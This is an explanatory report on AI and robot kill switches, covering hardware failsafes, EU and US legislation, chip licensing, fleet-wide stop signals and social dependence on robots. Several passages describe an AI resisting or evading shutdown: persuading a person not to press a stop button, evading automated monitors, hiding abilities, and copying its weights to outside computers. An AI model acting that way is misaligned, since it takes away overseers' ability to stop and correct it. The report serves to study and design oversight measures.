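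Quartz reports that Musk also said Optimus would be mechanically slow enough to run from, and that a person could most likely overpower it. Those physical limits would last only until Tesla fitted stronger motors. Tesla doesn't appear to have shown publicly that any version of Optimus contains the chip. Musk's remarks described what he thought important, and no customer or regulator could hold the company to them.

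Google DeepMind used a physical deactivation switch in robot trials it described in January 2024. Its AutoRT system used AI models to choose tasks for up to 20 robots at once in office buildings, and the robots carried out 77,000 trials over seven months. DeepMind instructed the AI, in written rules it called a robot constitution, to avoid tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. The robots also stopped automatically if the force on their joints passed a limit. A human supervisor with the switch kept every active robot in sight.

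The switch didn't rely on the AI understanding its rules, which was sensible because the models in the experiment invented their own tasks. But a supervisor had to be watching. If one person can watch five robots, a million robots need 200,000 people watching at any moment, which would defeat the purpose of most of the robots.

The Californian company Satyress relies most openly on hardware. In 2026 it presented ThreeHalves, a rescue robot for wildfires and toxic industrial sites. It has four legs, a human-like upper body, horns and chainsaw attachments, and stands more than six feet (1.8 metres) tall. According to *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’*, the company's website explains how to stop it. Brakes and locking pins are supposed to immobilise the robot if a system fails, and piercing its shared air reservoirs should also stop it.

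The website also lists places the robot has trouble reaching. An ordinary American doorway would slow it considerably, and it can't turn around in some narrow hallways. Buyers can order larger horns that keep it from going through a pedestrian door at all. A software update can't change the size of the horns, and a wide robot is easier to escape indoors, whatever has gone wrong with its program.

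These are the company's own claims about a machine still in development, and some people online suspect the whole thing is an art project. Satyress isn't developing ThreeHalves as an autonomous robot, so its safeguards aren't a response to an AI that resists its owner. Piercing a reservoir would require somebody to get close to the robot with a chainsaw or shoot at it, which may be illegal. The brakes and pins are the better part of the design because, if they work as described, nobody has to go near the robot.

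### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act classifies some AI systems as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to interrupt a system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

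Under Article 14, the stop button could be an icon on a screen, connected to the same program it is supposed to stop. The requirement for a safe state is more demanding and suits walking robots well. But the article doesn't define a safe state for any particular system or require the stop to work when the system's software fails.

Companies do not have to comply with the EU AI Act's high-risk rules yet. The rules were supposed to start applying in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the act itself lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

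### The American kill switch bill

On July 23, 2026, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act*. The bill would apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. It would cover companies that offered such a system to others through a hosted service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

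The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to make rules requiring these companies to maintain a "technical capability" to stop the model from producing answers, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. The bill doesn't specify a method, so a company could use a command in its own software, a switch on the power supply, or both, unless the Secretary's rules were more specific.

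The Secretary could also order a company to act after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended AI behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and an AI hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor. They also include a loss of control, which the bill defines broadly as an AI pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

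The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes this as a power over AI systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower in that the incident must already have happened, and broader in that some kinds of incident need not have hurt anyone. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. Lawyers could dispute whether that exclusion covers an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which began in a test but spread beyond it.

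A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and warn users as far as it could. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Officials would then check compliance, inspecting the site if necessary.

Disobeying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day. The smallest company covered by the bill, with $500 million a year in revenue from the system, earns about $1.4 million a day from it, so the maximum fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year, the maximum fine would be about 15% of daily revenue. That company could pay the fine and keep its model running, although the government could also take it to court.

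The bill would require the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The Secretary would also have to consider milder steps than a full shutdown, such as slowing the model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. But the bill doesn't require anyone to maintain a backup, so there may be no working backup to switch to.

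By September 20, 2026, the bill had stalled, The Indian Express reported. The government has other powers, as its order over Fable 5 showed.

### California's order and what followed

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful AI models to be able to promptly carry out a full shutdown (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). On September 18, 2026, he issued an executive order forming a panel to study the creation of a kill switch.

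The order didn't require any company to install a kill switch. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* explains that the order gave two state agencies until November 16 to recommend whether the law should require one, after experts had assessed whether a switch was technically feasible and would work. An independent body would keep checking any switch the law required. The experts would also consider a wider definition of the safety incidents that companies must report. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* says the wider definition would include losses of control such as the Hugging Face attack.

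The agencies' report recommends requiring large developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state would also gain the power to order a shutdown.

According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model, before issuing an order. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and cancel the order once the immediate danger had passed. The developer could challenge the order in court, but it would take effect immediately.

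California could therefore act before an incident, but the federal bill would not let the federal government do so. Suppose a company's staff discover during a test that a model has worked out how to copy its weights to outside computers but has not yet done it. If the evidence were strong enough, California could order the company to stop the model. The federal government would probably have to wait, because the discovery came from structured testing.

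These recommendations don't bind anyone either. Saxena reported on November 26, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, that Newsom's administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it before he left office. Legislators were due to return on December 7, so they would have little time to decide what counts as a convincing demonstration. A company could show that its stop command works on an ordinary day, but that wouldn't prove it works against a model trying to avoid being stopped.

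### The measures side by side

| Measure | Who must act | What must stop | Hardware or software | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU machinery law | Manufacturers | Dangerous machine processes | Physical control; circuits may include software | Yes |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Makers and installers of industrial robots | The robot | Physical control; circuits may include software | Voluntary |
| China's humanoid proposal | Robot makers | Simulated emotions | Not specified, probably software | No, under consultation |
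| List by Vermeer and colleagues | Manufacturers, if policymakers adopt it | Malfunctioning or hijacked robots | Both, mostly software | No |
| Musk's chip | Tesla | Optimus | Program on an unchangeable chip | No |
| AutoRT trials | Google DeepMind | Robots in the trials | Physical switch, plus software limits | No, company practice |
| ThreeHalves | Satyress | The robot | Brakes, pins and air reservoirs | No, company claim |
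| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI | The AI system | Left open | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large AI companies | The AI model | Left open | No, stalled in September 2026 |
| California's recommendations | Large developers and state officials | The AI model | Left open | No, needs legislation |

The two kinds of law differ for a practical reason. Whoever writes a rule for a saw knows which part is dangerous and that cutting power to the motor will stop it. An AI model may run in several data centres, and next year's may run on different equipment, so a rule requiring a particular switch could soon be out of date.

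A robot controlled over the internet by a large AI model could come under both kinds of law, and the two might not work well together. Suppose such a robot is lifting an old man out of bed when the government orders the company to stop the model. The company obeys within a minute, and the robot's arms stop receiving instructions. The man could fall to the floor unless a fallback controller inside the robot lowers him back onto the bed, and the House bill doesn't mention fallback controllers.

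## Would hardware failsafes work against a capable AI, an attacker or society's dependence?

Suppose every robot had a stop button, a clutch that limited its force, and a fallback controller that made it kneel before its power went off. These devices could still fail to protect people if an AI outmanoeuvred whoever held the button, if an attacker got control of the stop, or if society depended on the robots too much to stop them.

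### Talking somebody out of pressing the button

A person can press a stop button only if she has noticed the danger and is close enough to reach the button. A robot's hand can move half a metre before she reacts. At night in a care home, a carer 50 metres from a resident's room needs about half a minute to walk there once she knows something is wrong.

Automated monitors can raise the alarm, but they also miss attacks. Anthropic tested one against 40 simulated attacks by an AI, ten times each. According to Axios, the monitor missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight every time.

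The person also has to want to press the button, and an AI may be able to change her mind. In June 2026, researchers from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and two other institutions published *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a large test of how persuasive AI is. Participants discussed a British policy question by text with either a human or a leading AI model. The researchers measured how far participants' agreement with a position moved on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something neutral.

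The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 6.6 pence.

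The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. People were also bad at noticing false claims, since their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate.

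None of these experiments tested whether an AI could talk a person out of stopping a machine. The typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes, and a worker has far less time than that to stop a robot arm swinging towards her. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

Persuasion is a more plausible threat to slower decisions, such as whether to act on a warning or restart a robot that has stopped. Someone only has to agree to a restart once, so persuasion that wears off after an afternoon could be enough. The off-switch game shows why an AI might let a person decide, but an AI that can persuade that person also has some influence over the decision.

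People can protect themselves by settling the rule before the AI can argue. A hospital could require that a robot that has hit somebody stay off until an engineer who hasn't spoken to it has examined it. OpenAI has a similar rule for its own AI agents. When its monitoring system raises an alarm, staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, Axios reports. Making the AI write short, slow messages would probably help less, because the slowed-down AI still argued as well as a coached champion.

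### What automatic limits allow

A clutch in a robot's arm slips at the same torque however intelligent the program driving the motor is, so a more intelligent AI can't make the arm push harder. Automatic hardware is therefore more useful against a capable AI than a button, which a person could be persuaded not to press.

A force limit still allows any harm that takes less force. Suppose a clutch limits a robot's hand to 100 newtons. That is a firm push when spread over a palm of 100 square centimetres. The pressure is 100 times higher through a fingertip of one square centimetre, and higher still through the edge of a tool. A robot can also hurt a bedridden man by doing nothing, if he relies on it to turn him over.

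A failsafe in a robot stops only that robot. If the controlling model runs in a data centre, it can keep sending instructions to other robots or messages to people. Stopping the robot is still worthwhile, especially for people nearby, but stopping the model requires stopping the computers it runs on.

### Nvidia's objection to kill switches in chips

Some researchers want to build a way of doing this into the chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the American think tank CNAS, proposes putting a security module in every high-performance AI chip used in data centres. The module would stop the chip from working without a valid licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a variant called offline licensing, in which the chip uses up its licence as it calculates and then slows down or turns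 off.

A licence lets a chip run only while permission lasts, so nobody has to get a stop command through to it. The normally closed circuit of an emergency stop works the same way. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this a pause button, but it could be slow. If licences last 30 days and expire at scattered times, refusing to renew them would stop half the chips after 15 days and the last ones after 30. One-day licences would work much faster, but a fault that prevented renewals for a day would stop every chip.

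The chipmaker Nvidia opposes kill switches in its products. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., explained why in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The post appeared in August 2025, after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

Reber argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors." Hospital scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars contain Nvidia's chips, so anyone who stole the ability to disable the chips could do damage far beyond AI. He cites the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 with built-in access for the government. Researchers found serious flaws in it. He compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's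 parking brake.

CNAS had already answered part of this. It agrees that the Clipper chip was insecure, but argues that a licence doesn't need a secret back door or access to the customer's data. Its example of good design is Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module that lets only legitimate system software run on an iPhone. It would also use licences mainly on data-centre chips, so most scanners and cars should be unaffected.

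However, CNAS concedes that commercial versions of the technology aren't usually designed to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build adequate security. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more pessimistic, considering the security features of current and next-generation AI chips unlikely to be robust. It warns that a flaw could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

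One design tries to remove the single point of failure within the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of separate security blocks on each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Even 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100. But hardware takes years to design and manufacture, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, and new chips take even longer to replace old ones.

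Nvidia's objection is convincing against a secret command that could switch off any chip in the world, but weaker against an open licensing system for data centres. Even under that system, whoever issued the licences could shut down a large part of the AI industry by refusing to renew them, and would be an obvious target for attackers. Adding more security blocks to the chip would not reduce either risk.

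American lawmakers have so far concentrated on locating chips. The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify where advanced chips are, to prevent smuggling. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund supports the bill, and its page *The Chip Security Act* quotes a passage saying that the bill doesn't require a kill switch. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence bill.

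Nvidia has moved in the same direction and will require some overseas cloud companies to use a tool that verifies their chips' locations, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Its objection may be tested in 2027. Representative Bill Foster plans a bill that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

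### A stop signal for a million robots

Robots raise the same problem, because stopping many of them at once requires a remote signal, which an attacker may try to block or forge.

| Way of stopping | What it reaches | What could prevent the stop | Harm if somebody misuses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button on the robot | One robot | Nobody is close enough | One robot stops when it shouldn't |
| Short-range signal | A room or a building | Interference, or nobody on site | Every robot in the building stops at once |
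| Central command | The whole fleet | A network failure or an attack | Every robot stops at once, whatever it is carrying |

Misusing a central stop command could hurt many people even if every robot obeyed it correctly. Suppose one stop in 10,000 injures somebody because the robot falls over or drops what it is holding. A forged command to a million robots would then injure about 100 people.

Engineers can wire the receiver so that it can only stop the robot. Somebody who stole the codes could then cause a shutdown but couldn't order an attack. The encrypted link that Vermeer and colleagues propose for steering robots would be more useful in an emergency than a plain stop, but much more dangerous if an attacker took it over.

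Robots could instead stop whenever they lost a permission signal, as an unlicensed chip would. An attacker who blocked the signal would then stop the robots rather than keep them running. But a transmitter that broke or lost power would stop them too.

No signal will stop every robot. If a stop command works 99.9% of the time and the maker sends it to a million robots, 1,000 of them will keep moving. If those failures were random, caused by momentary interference for example, a second command would leave about one robot running. If the receivers were broken, or the attacker had disabled them, all 1,000 would keep moving.

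Somebody would then have to stop each robot in person. If 100 crews each needed an hour per robot, they would take ten hours. Until they arrived, people nearby would have to rely on each robot's stop button and on automatic limits that an attacker couldn't change remotely. A central command is therefore more useful alongside local safeguards than in place of them.

### A care home without its robots

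Even if a stop signal could reach every robot, people might depend on the robots too much to send it. For example, a care home might use ten robots to lift 40 residents who can't get out of bed by themselves. Each resident needs six lifts a day, so the robots do 240. Without the robots, each lift would take two carers with a hoist ten minutes. The home would need ten extra eight-hour shifts a day, and it no longer employs the carers who used to do this work.

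If one robot stops, the other nine can share its work by doing about 27 lifts a day each instead of 24. If all ten stop, staff can postpone the less urgent lifts while the manager calls a staffing agency and the home down the road. But if 500 homes use these robots and a fault affects the whole fleet, the homes will all call the same agencies on the same morning.

| What stops | Robots stopped | Extra shifts needed each day | Who could do the work |
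|---|---|---|---|
| One robot | 1 | 0 | The other nine robots |
| One home | 10 | 10 | Agency staff and neighbouring homes |
| The whole fleet | 5,000 | 5,000 | Agencies, which have 500 shifts to offer |

If the whole fleet were stopped, nine out of ten shifts would go unfilled. Residents left lying in one position would get pressure sores, and some would fall while trying to get up alone. A manager might therefore be right to leave faulty robots running. The stop button doesn't reduce any of the costs in the cost-of-stopping formula.

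A staged stop can reduce them. Each robot would first finish its lift and put the resident down safely. A different 50 homes could then stop their robots each day while engineers fixed the fault overnight. This would need 500 extra shifts a day, which the agencies could only just supply.

The last group would wait nine days, and the average robot would run with the fault for four and a half days, or 22,500 robot-days across 5,000 robots. If the fault injures one person every 10,000 robot-days, the delay will cause about two injuries, probably far fewer than thousands of unfilled shifts would. If it injures one person every 100 robot-days, the delay will cause 225 injuries, and an immediate stop looks much better. The people in charge therefore need a rough estimate of the danger, perhaps within an hour. If an attacker controls the robots, staging is a bad idea because the attacker can use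 the ones still running.

Separating essential services also makes a stop less disruptive. Unplugging a data centre to stop an AI may cut off important computing unrelated to AI, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping the two in different places. A care home could similarly buy its lifting robots and its medicine robots from different makers to reduce the chance of losing both at once.

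### Drills and spare staff

The home could also practise by having staff do every lift by hand one day a month. They would find out whether the hoists worked and whether new carers knew how to use them. The drills would require 120 extra shifts a year. If staff began each drill by sending the real stop signal while the robots were idle, they would also find any robot that didn't respond.

But a drill doesn't provide enough people for a real shutdown. Its ten shifts a month are about half of one carer's job, while a week without robots would take 70 shifts. 500 homes could share a reserve of trained carers large enough for one home at little cost to each, but it would be almost useless if all their robots stopped together. Preparing for that would take thousands of carers, and the homes bought the robots partly to avoid paying for carers.

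This is a problem for social policy as much as for engineering. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants, calls technical solutions "necessary but not sufficient" for AI safety. Its section on controlling AI after release includes research on making society more resilient, along with ways to monitor AI systems and intervene.

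### Who may order a stop?

Who should order a stop probably depends on how much it would halt. Salesforce already sells a product for AI agents that, according to Axios, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's whole account.

In the care home, anybody in the room should be able to stop a robot without asking permission or getting into trouble for a false alarm. The manager on duty could stop all ten, because she can find out which residents are being lifted and who is free to help. These local powers matter because, as Vermeer and colleagues warn, robots will vastly outnumber the officials who oversee them.

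Authority over the whole fleet is harder to assign. The maker knows the robots best, but it loses money and customers if it admits to a serious fault. A government doesn't have that conflict of interest, but it may know less about the fault and could misuse the power, for example by switching off the robots of a company it dislikes.

Requiring both to agree would protect against misuse but make a necessary stop harder. Suppose each has a 1% chance of falling for a forged request in a given year, and a 95% chance of agreeing in time to a stop that is really needed. If their mistakes are independent, the two rules compare like this:

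| Who has to agree | Chance of a false stop in a year | Chance of missing a necessary stop |
|---|---|---|
| Either one | About 2% | 0.25% |
| Both | 0.01% | About 10% |

If the homes had no spare staff, a false stop could be a disaster, so requiring both to agree to a stop would make sense. If the homes could manage for a day without robots, letting either one order a stop would be safer. As a compromise, either could order a stop for a few hours, but both would have to agree to extend it. OpenAI's rule of pausing when in doubt suits AI agents whose work can wait, but it would be reckless for care robots unless somebody was ready to take over the lifting.

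### Which premises does a failsafe answer?

Hardware failsafes best address the original argument's fourth premise, that software controls are not enough for a fast, strong robot. An independent cut-off or clutch works even if the software crashes or an attacker takes control of it, but the robot still needs software to recognise some dangers.

Failsafes partly address the third premise, that people can't count on outrunning or overpowering a robot. Automatic limits can make the robot weaker or slower, but only as far as its job allows. People often press a stop button too late.

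The second premise, that some AI will become impossible to stop, has four meanings, and a hardware failsafe helps with two of them. It provides a way to stop a robot that otherwise has none. It also helps against an AI that resists being stopped, because the AI can't override a well-separated cut-off, although it may still persuade somebody not to use it. But a failsafe in a robot does nothing about copies of the AI on computers elsewhere. It doesn't address entrenchment either, because stopping an AI that society depends on would be just as disruptive with a failsafe.

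It also does not affect the first premise, because people can keep building AI into the services they rely on even if their robots have stop buttons. They might even do so faster if the buttons made them feel safe.

The fifth premise is that a failsafe can be independent of the robot's software, and the sixth is that using it leaves people safer. Both usually hold for a factory arm but only partly for a walking robot. A care robot holding a resident in the air also has to put him down before it stops.
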